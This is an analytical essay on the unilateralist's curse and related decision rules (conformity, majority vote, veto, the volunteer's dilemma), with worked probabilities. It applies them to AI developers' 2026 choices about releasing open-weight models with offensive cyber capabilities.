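# When Unilateralist Reasoning Favors Action over Restraint in AI Development

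## What is the unilateralist's curse, and why is it read as advice to hold back?

The unilateralist's curse is a tendency of well-meaning groups to act too often. It arises when several people or organizations could each take some step without the others' consent, and they disagree about whether the step would do good. Whoever has the most optimistic estimate goes ahead. That estimate is usually too high, so somebody takes the step more often than is best, even if everyone wants only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the standard account, with a small mathematical model and a rule for correcting the tendency.

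AI developers faced roughly this situation in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the company gave access only to trusted defenders. By August the Chinese developer Z.ai had a model with similar skills, GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

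Z.ai also hesitated to release its model's weights, the numerical settings that outsiders need to run and alter a model on their own machines. It presented the model on 14 August but withheld the weights for two weeks, saying that the model had become better at finding security holes than planned (Cornelißen, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Other Chinese firms took different approaches. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max without open weights, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' offensive cyber skills, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Moonshot then released its weights in November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

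No shared standard governed these choices, and each developer relied on its own judgment. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes this gap. But one release was enough to make the capability widely available, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that nobody can recall every copy of a model once the public can download it.

It also wasn't obvious who was right. The capability is dual-use, since a model that finds a hole in a program helps both the people who want to patch it and the people who want to break in. Informed observers weighed these uses very differently. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, repeats his earlier view that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, though he admits to being nervous about it. He quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said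 the same model in criminal hands would have been "an actual disaster".

### The 2016 model

Suppose each of N actors can carry out some initiative. Its true value for the common good, V, may be positive or negative, and none of the actors knows it. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Bostrom and colleagues write F for the cumulative distribution function of the errors, so F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x.

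Suppose V is negative, so that the best outcome is for nobody to act. An actor then goes wrong only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, that is, larger than −V. The chance of this is

p = 1 − F(−V).

Because the errors are independent, all N actors refrain with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

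If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and V is −1, the step is harmful by about as much as a typical error of judgment. A single actor then has a 15.9% chance of taking it by mistake. Although actors in a larger group are no more reckless individually, the chance that at least one takes the step rises to 29.2% with two actors, 49.9% with four, and 57.8% with five. One of the paper's opening examples has twenty nations that can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate aerosols. With twenty actors, the chance is 96.8%.

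P also depends on how harmful the step is. If the step is worth −0.1, the chance that at least one of five actors takes it is 95%, since about half of all estimates of such a small harm come out positive. If it is worth −2, the chance is only 11%. These figures all rise with more actors, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, prove that P approaches 1 as N grows. As long as an error big enough to mislead is possible, F(−V) is less than 1, so its Nth power shrinks toward zero as N increases.

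The name alludes to the winner's curse in auctions. If bidders each estimate what an oil field is worth and the highest bidder gets it, the winner has probably overestimated and paid too much. The unilateralist's curse also contrasts with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why groups judge well. As a group grows, the average of its members' independent estimates tends to approach the truth, but the highest estimate rises further above it. When any member can act alone, the person with the highest estimate of an action's value decides whether it happens.

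When V is positive, somebody ought to act, and the group fails only if every member underestimates the value badly enough to refrain. For a step worth +1, a lone actor misses the opportunity 15.9% of the time, whereas four actors all miss it about once in 1,600 cases. Bostrom and colleagues therefore see "no problem for positive initiatives", because somebody will very probably go ahead even if one or two actors are too cautious. The asymmetry arises because one actor is enough to take the step, so a single misjudgment can bring about a bad step, but a good one is prevented only if everybody misjudges it.

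### The assumptions

The actors in the model all want the common good and differ only in their estimates of how much an initiative would contribute to it. AI developers also have products to sell, and a firm that releases something harmful because it is profitable has an incentive problem instead. The curse would remain even if every firm were public-spirited. This makes it a more surprising result than the familiar complaint about greed, but the formula cannot by itself explain why a particular company released a particular AI model.

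The model assumes that the actors' errors are independent. Real developers read each other's technical reports, watch each other's releases and hire from one another (Tencent's chief AI scientist used to work at OpenAI). If all four actors made the same error, they would behave as one, and the chance of a mistaken act at V = −1 would stay at 15.9%. Partly shared errors would put it between that and 49.9%, so 49.9% is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge in a note that real actors will have overlapping information and will be unsure how many others there are, and that a model with these features would be far more complex.

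The errors also center on zero, so nobody in the model is systematically optimistic or pessimistic. General optimism would make mistaken acts more likely, but that is a separate problem that also affects someone acting alone. General pessimism could sometimes offset the curse, though Bostrom and colleagues suggest in a note to the 2013 version that this may be rare.

The formula rests on the assumption that a step has the same value whoever takes it. This is true of leaking a secret, which is equally out whichever scientist leaks it, but less true of releasing an AI model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the model scored 81.0% on the company's own benchmark, against 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures. Nobody outside the company has verified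 these figures. Someone could consistently have opposed the release of GLM-5.3 and accepted that of K3.1 Pro. N should therefore include only actors whose step would have about the same effects, and there may be fewer of them than there are firms in the market.

The model assumes that actors who decide a step is good can take it without spending money or time. The reassuring remark about positive initiatives depends on this assumption, but many useful steps take somebody's money or time while the benefit goes to everyone. Economists call such a benefit a public good if people can enjoy it whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's use leaves no less for the next. Open-source software is close to a pure example. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favor of open models, points out that such software now supports most of the internet. A company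 can build on it without ever having contributed a line of code, and so can free-ride, leaving others to provide a benefit that it will enjoy anyway.

The model does not assume that the action is irreversible, although most of the well-known examples are, such as Thomas Austin's release of a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Bostrom and colleagues observe that the curse persists in a milder form when an action can be undone, since the group still wastes effort undoing it and may not notice the damage in time. Publishing an AI model's weights is at the severe end of this range.

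### The principle of conformity

In the model, someone almost always takes the good steps, but someone also takes the bad ones far too often. The only useful correction is therefore toward restraint, which is why people usually read the curse as advice to hold back. Shorter retellings often reduce it to a rule of thumb that one should not do what others could have done but haven't.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" proposes a more careful rule than simply holding back. It defines a unilateralist situation as one in which each member of a group can undertake or block an initiative, whatever the others want. In such a situation, the principle of conformity tells an actor working for the common good to lower its likelihood of acting or blocking alone to the level expected in advance to remove the group's bias. The rule covers blocking because a group whose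 members each hold a veto is biased toward inaction. There are three ways to remove the bias.

One way to avoid the curse is for the actors to deliberate together, pooling their data and reasoning in the hope of resolving their disagreement. Often they cannot. They may not know who the others are, and talking takes time. Sometimes the dispute is about disclosure itself. Scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding, for example, cannot consult widely about it without spreading it. Even fully informed people may still disagree.

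An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, which is evidence that the step is worth less than it seems. So the actor should ask what the step is probably worth if its own estimate is the highest in the group. Sensible bidders at an auction do the same when they bid less than they think a lot is worth, which is called bid shading.

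Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a case in which both true values and errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate exceeds 0. With two actors the best threshold is 0.54, and with four it is 1. If four actors all use a threshold of 1, they take a step worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they all use a threshold of 0. They still take a step worth +1 in 94% of cases. With a threshold of 0 they would almost never miss that good step, but the loss is modest compared with the mistakes the higher threshold prevents.

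The calculation needs a known number of actors and a value measurable on a single scale. Real cases seldom have either, and the paper concedes that the method may typically be infeasible.

The remaining option, deference in action, requires less calculation. Actors keep their own opinion of the step but let the group, or someone on its behalf, decide whether to take it. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" sums this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest member decide, because one person's unbiased judgment lacks the bias toward action that arises when any member can act alone. A more practical norm is to defer to existing laws and customs where these prevent unilateral action. Scientific journals adopted a similar norm when they agreed to screen papers that might help makers of biological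 weapons. National law, however, moves the problem up to the level of countries, where the one that judges the step most favorably is the most likely to permit it. This is a serious limit for AI, which has developers in both the United States and China.

Where no suitable institution exists, the actors can create a procedure. American microbiologists did so in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until the Asilomar conference the following year could agree on guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues propose a majority-vote norm, under which each actor promotes a vote among those able to take the step, abides by the result and encourages others to do the same. A majority vote follows the median estimate, so one extreme optimist cannot sway it. If the actors cannot communicate, each can follow a predicted-vote norm and act only if it judges that a majority of them would be in favor. Such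 predictions will be rough, since people overestimate how many others agree with them, but the norm still helps as long as the optimists realize that they are more optimistic than most of the others.

The paper leaves open the harder question of who should have a vote. A step that only three actors can take may affect millions of people. A vote among only those three may also be skewed, since some actors thought the step was a bad idea and so never developed the ability to take it. Moonshot's filtering shows how this could happen in AI. A developer that strips dangerous skills from its model on principle can no longer release those skills, and under the majority-vote norm it would lose its say over whether others should.

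None of these norms requires unanimity. Bostrom and colleagues do not propose strict deference, the much stronger rule that one may act only if every other actor able to take the step also favors it. The following numbers compare the chance that the step goes ahead under these rules in the model, for five actors with the same normal errors as before.

| Rule the group follows | Step worth −1 | Step worth +1 |
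|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 57.8% | 99.99% |
| One designated member decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Strict deference | 0.01% | 42.2% |

Strict deference, which means never acting while a single peer objects, all but eliminates bad steps but also blocks good ones more than half the time. A majority vote blocks only about three good steps in a hundred and still stops nearly all the bad ones. Someone who reads the curse as requiring strict deference therefore adopts the rule that blocks by far the most good steps, and replaces a bias toward action with a bias against it.

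The authors claim only a prima facie case even for the milder principle. Members of a group may already be reluctant to act alone, out of habit or respect for authority, and following the principle would make them more reluctant. They think the principle is decisive where the curse's push toward action is stronger than whatever holds the group back.

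## When does the same reasoning favor acting?

The advice to hold back fits a group in which any member can take a step and nobody can stop it. The reasoning behind the 2016 model gives much weaker support to restraint, and sometimes supports acting, when any member can block the step, when members already hesitate to act alone, or when only one member is able to act.

### When anyone can block

In the blocking case, which Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling, a step goes ahead only if every member of the group allows it. They describe this as "formally equivalent" to the curse with the sign reversed. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel promises to release the dead god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so Baldr remains in the underworld.

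The algebra is short. Suppose each of N actors lets a step through if its own estimate of the step's value V is above zero. This happens with probability 1 − F(−V), which equals F(V) if errors in both directions are equally likely. All N let the step through with probability F(V)^N, so the chance that at least one of them blocks it is

1 − F(V)^N.

This is the formula for the unilateralist's curse with V in place of −V. If errors have a standard deviation of 1, five well-meaning actors who each hold a veto will block a step worth +1 in 57.8% of cases, as often as five who can each act alone will take a step worth −1.

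Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. In the early years, the Soviet Union used its veto to keep new members out of the United Nations. In 2011 the United States vetoed a draft condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. Bostrom and colleagues accept that some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect honest differences about the common good, and in their model such differences are enough for one member to block a worthwhile resolution. Treaties that every signatory must ratify have the same weakness.

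Someone with a veto changes the outcome only if everybody else approves, so before blocking a step they should ask what it is probably worth if their own estimate is the lowest in the group. The thresholds from the 2016 model change sign, so each of four veto-holders should block only if their estimate is below −1. Following the principle of conformity can therefore mean holding back from objecting as well as from acting.

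It isn't always obvious which of these a person is doing. A forum member who posts something most other members think harmful is acting alone. If the forum then lets any one of a board of reviewers reject a post, each reviewer can also decide the matter alone. The argument applies equally to the reviewers, even if they think of the author as the unilateralist, and a larger board makes the bias toward rejection worse.

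The philosopher William MacAskill describes this problem in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022), an essay on effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He calls it the "bureaucrat's curse", a name he credits to Nick Beckstead. Everyone has a veto over everyone else, so the most pessimistic person decides. MacAskill had seen something close to it among people who were trying to avoid the unilateralist's curse. They would ask for feedback on a plan, and if one person objected strongly, going ahead would feel irresponsible even when it was right. He had also heard people cite the danger of acting unilaterally as a reason for organizations not to compete with each other.

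The planner in MacAskill's example gives every adviser a veto by treating any objection as final, though nobody has a formal one. The effect grows with the number of people consulted. If a plan is worth +0.5, half the size of a typical error, a planner who decides alone goes ahead 69.1% of the time. A planner who also consults four others, and drops the plan if any of them objects, goes ahead 15.8% of the time. With nine advisers, this falls to 2.5%. More conscientious planners consult more people, so under this rule they abandon more good plans. They can avoid this by still consulting others but following the median view, as MacAskill recommends.

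A veto biases a group toward inaction only if it stops members from acting. Countries that fail to get a resolution through the Security Council sometimes act outside it, and an author rejected by one forum can post on another. If many such routes exist, one optimist can again act without the others' agreement.

### How much agreement to require

Requiring two, three or four of a group's five members to agree falls between letting anyone act and letting anyone block. The table gives the chance that the group takes a step under each rule, with the same normal errors as before. These steps are closer calls than those worth 1 or −1, because their value is half a typical error.

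| Members who must favor the step | Step worth +0.5 | Step worth −0.5 | Wrong decisions, if both kinds of step are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five (anyone may act) | 99.7% | 84.2% | 42.2% |
| Two of five | 96.6% | 48.9% | 26.2% |
| Three of five (majority vote) | 82.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| Four of five | 51.1% | 3.4% | 26.2% |
| Five of five (strict deference) | 15.8% | 0.3% | 42.2% |

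The rules in the top and bottom rows are equally bad. When anyone may act, the group takes 84.2% of the harmful steps, and under strict deference it misses 84.2% of the good ones. Both rules do worse than letting one randomly chosen member decide, which would give 30.9% wrong decisions. A person who responds to the curse by waiting for everyone's agreement therefore replaces a bias toward acting with an equally large bias toward restraint.

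The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985) compared such rules long before the curse was named. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* considers an organization with two reviewers who can tell each other only whether they think a project is good or bad. Either reviewer can approve a project in what the paper calls a polyarchy, while both must approve it in a hierarchy. The polyarchy accepts more bad projects than the hierarchy but rejects fewer good ones.

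The choice of rule matters only when the reviewers disagree. Let α be the share of projects that are good, x₁ the gain from a good project and x₂ the loss from a bad one. A reviewer approves a good project with probability p₁ and a bad one with the smaller probability p₂. Approval by either reviewer is then the better rule if

αx₁p₁(1 − p₁) > (1 − α)x₂p₂(1 − p₂).

Once the common factor of 2 cancels, the left side is the expected gain from good projects that the reviewers disagree about, and the right side is the expected loss from bad projects that they disagree about. One approval should be enough if the projects they disagree about are worth doing on average, which a blanket rule in either direction doesn't take into account.

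*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees of any size. A majority vote is the best rule if the expected harm from the bad projects that come up equals the expected benefit from the good ones, and members are equally prone to both kinds of mistake. A committee should usually require less agreement when most projects are good and more when most are bad.

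The five actors in the table show roughly how lopsided the stakes must be before one objection should block the step. Each actor judges correctly 69.1% of the time, so a favorable vote multiplies the odds that the step is good by 2.24 (0.691 divided by 0.309), and an unfavorable vote divides them by the same number. Four votes in favor and one against multiply the odds by 2.24³, or about 11, so overriding the lone objector is right unless β is greater than 11. A majority vote is best for any β between about 0.45 and 2.2, a four-fifths rule between 2.2 and 11, and strict deference between 11 and 57. Above 57, the group shouldn't act even if all five are in favor.

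Some steps do have stakes like these. Publishing a method for making a pathogen spread more easily might kill millions of people and at best save some laboratories a few months, so one informed objection could reasonably be enough to stop it. But anyone who makes this argument about a particular step should be able to defend the ratio of 11 to 1 for that step. The same calculation also limits the case for acting alone, since letting any one of the five go ahead over the objections of the other four is best only if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms by more than 11 to 1.

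These figures, like the original ones, assume that errors are independent. They also treat every vote as a plain yes or no, although an objector who has found a specific danger should count for more than one who is vaguely uneasy. Sah and Stiglitz note that more levels of approval take more time, which strengthens the case for fewer, but they think the case for more may be stronger when one organization's choices affect the projects of others.

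### When the group already leans against acting

The curse is only one influence on how often people act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that if a group is already reluctant to act alone, conformity makes it more reluctant. They concede more in response to the objection that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries would have stopped them, accepting that the curse, though real, may have done good on balance in the past. If scholars were once far too deferential to authority, a tendency for the most optimistic to act would have brought them closer to the right amount of independence.

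Whether this still holds depends on the field. Bostrom and colleagues think the old bias has weakened in science, because researchers since the Enlightenment have won prizes and honors for being original and first. They conclude that the curse may now be a greater danger in science than ever. MacAskill saw the opposite bias among charities. He argues that people criticize an organization that acts and gets it wrong, but nobody criticizes a person for failing to found an organization that should have existed. Founders who expect blame for mistakes but not for inaction will hold back too often.

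MacAskill's evidence is mostly his own experience. He wrote in May 2022, when the effective altruism movement expected to give away billions from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He judged that effective altruists were managing the risk of doing harm "pretty well" and were more likely to fail by being too timid. FTX collapsed that November, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. These events cast doubt on MacAskill's judgment that the movement was too cautious overall, but less on his observation about blame, which concerns people's incentives and doesn't depend on how much money they have.

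A group can also lean against acting because of its procedures. Sah and Stiglitz look at what they call a polyarchy of hierarchies, in which several separate organizations can each approve a project, but only if everyone in the organization's own chain of approval agrees. They compare it loosely to a market economy. With m organizations, n approvals needed in each, and a probability p that any one reviewer approves, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

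1 − (1 − pⁿ)^m.

Suppose five AI developers could each publish a tool, and each requires three of its staff to sign off. If the tool is worth +0.5, each reviewer approves it with probability 0.691, each developer publishes it with probability 0.33, and at least one of the five publishes it with probability 86.6%. If the tool is worth −0.5, the probability that at least one publishes it is 13.8%. The internal checks remove most of the curse, and the result is slightly better than a majority vote among five individuals, though it requires the judgment of fifteen people.

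Suppose the developers read about the curse and agree that none will publish unless most of them have approved the tool internally. The chance of publishing the good tool falls from 86.6% to 20.6%, or to 0.4% under strict deference. The chance of publishing the bad tool also falls, from 13.8% to almost zero, but the group was already making few such mistakes, so its members have corrected for the same problem twice.

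This calculation overstates the benefit of internal review because it assumes that three colleagues make independent errors, when they work from the same documents and have the same employer. If they always agreed, each developer would behave like one person, and at least one of the five would again publish the harmful tool 84.2% of the time. A company that expects to make money from a release also leans toward releasing it, which leaves more bias for conformity to correct. A developer that wants to discount the curse because its own procedures are cautious needs to know how independent its reviewers are and what would happen to one who opposed a release.

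### When nobody else could have acted

The curse arises because, when several actors could each take a step, the most optimistic one is the most likely to take it. If only one actor can take the step, there is no such selection. A nation that alone had the technology to cool the planet could still be wrong, and it might have no right to decide for everyone else. But other nations' inaction would give it no reason to lower its own estimate of the benefits, because they couldn't have acted.

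The difference is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose, as in the paper's worked example, that true values and errors both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that an actor's estimate is +1. If nobody else could have acted, the step is worth +0.5 on average, because on average half of the estimate is error, and the actor should go ahead. If four others also assessed the step and all reached negative estimates, the expected value drops to about −0.54, and the actor should not take the step.

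Counting the others correctly is therefore essential, and an actor can easily undercount. The count should include those who never developed the ability to take the step because they disliked it, since they also judged against it. It should also include anyone who had the chance earlier and passed it up. Others may be working in secret. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realized in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments, and he was right.

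An actor can also overestimate how many others have considered a step and declined to take it. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it is alone and an even chance that four others have examined the step, and it sees that nobody has acted. If its own estimate is +1, there is only about a 6% chance that four others, judging independently, would all have reached negative estimates, whereas if it is alone, there is nobody else to act. The actor should therefore raise its probability of being alone from 50% to about 94%, which makes its expected value for the step +0.44, not far below the +0.5 of a sole actor. The absence of action is weak evidence against a step unless there is good reason to believe that others considered it and declined.

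### Actors who think about when their choice matters

The actors in the basic model follow their own estimates and never ask what the others' inaction means. More sophisticated actors would ask, but they would neither escape the curse nor become paralyzed. This follows from a result in voting theory that Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in a 1998 paper on juries, which applies directly to the curse.

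Suppose five researchers could each publish the same paper, which is equally likely to be good or harmful. Each privately judges which it is, with a 75% chance of being right, and they can't talk to each other. If the paper is harmful and each researcher acts on their own judgment, there is a 76.3% chance that at least one of them publishes it.

A researcher with a favorable impression may notice that her choice matters only if the other four stay silent. If they stay silent only when their impressions are unfavorable, there are four unfavorable impressions against her one, and the chance that the paper is good is 1 in 28, or 3.6%. She should then stay silent too. But the others can reason the same way. If they all stay silent whatever they think, their silence carries no information, and she is left with her own impression, which is right 75% of the time, so she should publish. If everyone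 reaches that conclusion, silence again indicates an unfavorable impression, and the reasoning repeats.

The stable outcome is for each researcher to stay silent after an unfavorable impression and, after a favorable one, to publish only some of the time. Let s be the accuracy of the impressions, n the number of researchers and a the chance of publishing after a favorable impression. Let t be the threshold, meaning how sure a researcher must be that the paper is good before she wants it published. A threshold of 50% treats publishing a harmful paper and losing a good one as equally serious. At 70%, publishing a harmful paper is 2.3 times as serious. The researchers are indifferent between publishing and staying silent when

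[s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − sa) / (1 − (1 − s)a)]^(n−1) = t / (1 − t).

The first bracket is the evidence from a researcher's own favorable impression, and the second is the evidence from one other researcher's silence. Silence is weaker evidence when researchers often stay silent despite a favorable impression. With a 50% threshold, a researcher with a favorable impression publishes 43% of the time in a group of five and 15% of the time in a group of fifteen.

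The group still fails to publish some good papers and publishes some harmful ones. As the group grows, the share of good papers that nobody publishes approaches K^(−s/(2s−1)), and the share of harmful papers that somebody publishes approaches 1 − K^(−(1−s)/(2s−1)), where K = s(1 − t) / [(1 − s)t]. With 75% accuracy (s) and a 50% threshold (t), K is 3, and a very large group fails to publish 19.2% of good papers and publishes 42.3% of harmful ones. With a 70% threshold, it fails to publish 68.6% of good papers and publishes 11.8% of harmful ones.

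Reasoning carefully on one's own is much better than following first impressions, which in a very large group would lead to the publication of nearly every harmful paper. But it is a poor substitute for finding out what the others think. At the 50% threshold, the large group is wrong 30.8% of the time on average, whereas one researcher chosen at random would be wrong 25% of the time. Five researchers who took a majority vote would be wrong only 10.4% of the time, and a larger group that voted would do better still.

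Other people's restraint is evidence against a step only if they would have acted had they thought it good. If everyone in a community has learned about the curse and routinely holds back, their restraint is very weak evidence against the step, and someone with good evidence for acting should give that evidence more weight. The argument for holding back therefore becomes somewhat weaker as more people follow it.

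In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's original setting, a jury can convict only if all its members agree, so any juror can block a conviction. A juror's vote matters only when all the others have voted to convict, which is evidence of guilt. Some jurors will therefore vote to convict against their own impression, and the jury can convict more innocent people than it would under majority rule. In the blocking case, giving everyone a veto is likewise an unreliable safeguard, even against harmful steps, because each veto-holder may reason that so many approving colleagues can't all be wrong.

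There is some evidence that people do sometimes reason like this, taking into account when their choice matters. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey gave groups of three or six volunteers a task resembling a jury's. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information indicated innocence. The theory predicted individuals' behavior well, but the groups' decisions departed from it. A short laboratory task is also very different from a decision about publishing research.

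Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* disputes the case against unanimity by adding communication between jurors and the possibility of a mistrial to the models. Jurors who can talk have less need to guess what their colleagues' votes mean, and the same is true of researchers who can compare notes before anyone publishes. A mistrial leaves the question open for another jury, and holding back often leaves it open too. A group that withholds a paper today can usually publish it next month, but it can't withdraw one that the public has already read. If little is lost by delay, this favors waiting while the actors consult. Otherwise, an actor should weigh the loss from waiting against the risk of acting too soon.

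## Why might nobody take a step that most judge good?

Acting costs nothing in the 2016 model, but many useful steps are expensive. A company that builds a tool for detecting deception in AI models pays its engineers for months, and if it then gives the tool away, most of the benefit goes to other people.

A cost like this changes the outcome even if nobody deliberately leaves the work to others. Suppose a developer would pay the full cost of a tool but receive only a tenth of its total benefit. If it considers only its own gains and losses, it builds the tool only when it thinks the total benefit is more than ten times the cost. The cost therefore raises the estimated benefit an actor needs before it acts, much as deliberate bid shading does.

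Suppose five actors, with the same normal errors as before, each need an estimate above 1 before they act. At least one of them takes a step worth −1 in 10.9% of cases, compared with 57.8% when acting is free, and none of them takes a step worth +1 in 3.1%. If the cost is high enough that they need an estimate above 2, somebody takes the harmful step in 0.7% of cases, but nobody takes the good one in 42.2%. A moderate cost can thus correct most of the curse by itself. A group that faces a high cost and also follows the principle of conformity is correcting for a bias that the cost has already removed.

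### When one contribution is enough

The economist Scott Barrett classifies global public goods by whose effort they depend on. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary that draws on his work, gives the example of an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 25 years. If one country deflects it, everybody is safe, so asteroid defense is a single-best-effort public good. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link, because the disease could have survived in any country that failed to control it. Slowing climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. In the early 1980s, the economist Jack Hirshleifer had proposed a category similar to single best effort, "best-shot" goods, which one party can supply alone, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the American central bank.

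Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, thinks single-best-effort goods tend to be undersupplied without coordination. One nation may gain more than it spends, but leaders would rather let another country that can afford it pay. The Resources commentary is more confident that someone will act, and argues that a single country would find it worthwhile to deflect the asteroid at its own expense.

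Barrett's table, which AI Impacts (2016) reproduces, lists both knowledge and geoengineering as single-best-effort goods. The pairing is odd because people usually worry about too little basic research and too much unilateral geoengineering. One actor can supply either, but the costs are very different.

*A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (Weitzman, 2012) builds its analysis on this difference. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions is expensive, so each country has a reason to free-ride and the world does too little. Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere might cost only a few billion dollars a year, so a single frightened country could pay for it and impose the side effects on everybody else. Weitzman calls this a "free driver" problem, in which an action happens too much because it is cheap. As in the curse, the actor most eager to act decides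 for the rest, although Weitzman's countries differ in what they want, whereas the actors in the curse differ only in what they believe.

Voting helps much more with free drivers than with free riders. In Weitzman's model, a supermajority vote produces the best outcome for the group, and he observes that free driving avoids the difficult question of how to share the costs. Free riding raises that question, so the majority-vote norm that Bostrom and colleagues propose can stop a bad step without securing funding for a good one. Even if five developers vote unanimously that somebody should build a safety tool, they still have to decide who will pay for it.

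AI Impacts applies Barrett's categories to a future in which governments lead the development of AI far more capable than people. It classes the technical problem of controlling such a system as single-best-effort, since one good solution would be enough for everybody. It classes preventing a development race as mutual restraint, since all the countries involved would have to hold back. A government or company acting alone could therefore solve the technical problem but could not prevent a race.

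### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyzes what happens when any one of several people could supply such a good, but each would prefer that somebody else did. The usual example is a group of bystanders at an accident, where one call for help is enough. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) sets out the standard solution.

Suppose each of N actors gains b if at least one of them acts, and each one who acts loses c, which is less than b. They all know the step is good, but they can't communicate. An actor who acts gets b − c. One who waits gets b if somebody else acts and nothing otherwise. If each of the others waits with probability q, waiting yields b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average.

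If acting were clearly better than waiting, everybody would act, and then each would do better to leave it to the rest. If waiting were clearly better, nobody would act, and then each would do better to step in. When all the actors behave alike, the only stable outcome is therefore one in which they are indifferent:

b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all N actors stay out is q^N, or

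(c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table gives the results when acting costs a fifth of what each actor would gain.

| Number of actors | Chance that a given actor acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | none |
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33.1% | 13.4% | 53.5% |
| 10 | 16.4% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 18.4% | 49.1% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%. A larger group contains more potential volunteers, but each is less willing to act, and this outweighs the extra numbers. Adding actors therefore makes the step less likely even though everybody agrees that it is good, whereas in the unilateralist's curse adding actors makes the step more likely.

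The group also wastes effort, since two or more actors take the same step about half the time. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) shows that even if the group avoids this waste by picking only one of its volunteers to do the job, a larger group is still more likely than a smaller one to have no volunteers.

The formula also implies that the chance that nobody acts never exceeds c/b. If a step costs each actor 1% of what that actor would gain, even a huge group fails to take it at most 1% of the time. This largely settles the disagreement over asteroids, because a country facing extinction would gain so much from deflection that free-riding would be a minor risk. Anomaly's worry applies better to goods whose cost is a large fraction of what any one country gains.

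If a step costs more than any single actor would gain from it, nobody takes it, however many actors there are. Suppose a tool costs $1 million to build and would save each of five developers $400,000. The tool is worth $2 million to them together, but each would lose $600,000 by building it alone. They need an agreement to share the cost, or somebody willing to take a loss.

Unselfish actors do much better, but they can still all fail to act. Suppose each of five actors gives the benefits and burdens of all five the same weight as its own. Replacing b with 5b in the same reasoning lowers the chance that nobody acts from 13.4% to 1.8%. Some failures remain because the actors can't communicate and want to avoid duplicating a step that only one of them needs to take.

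The obvious remedy is communication. Diekmann notes that the equilibrium gives each actor a very low payoff, no better than it could guarantee itself by always volunteering, and that the game has a definitive rational solution only if the players can communicate freely. The game also has N other equilibria, each with a different actor as the only volunteer, but nothing in the game determines which actor that will be. A developer can settle this by publicly committing to fund a piece of work, and the others can then spend their money on something else. If it does the work secretly, the others may duplicate it or keep waiting for somebody to start.

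### What happens in experiments

Real groups often do better than the formula predicts. In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) ran the game in laboratory groups of various sizes. As predicted, individuals volunteered less often in larger groups. But contrary to the theory, larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer. Guha reports similar results from other experiments, including one by Franzen (1995) in which somebody always volunteered in groups of more than nine people.

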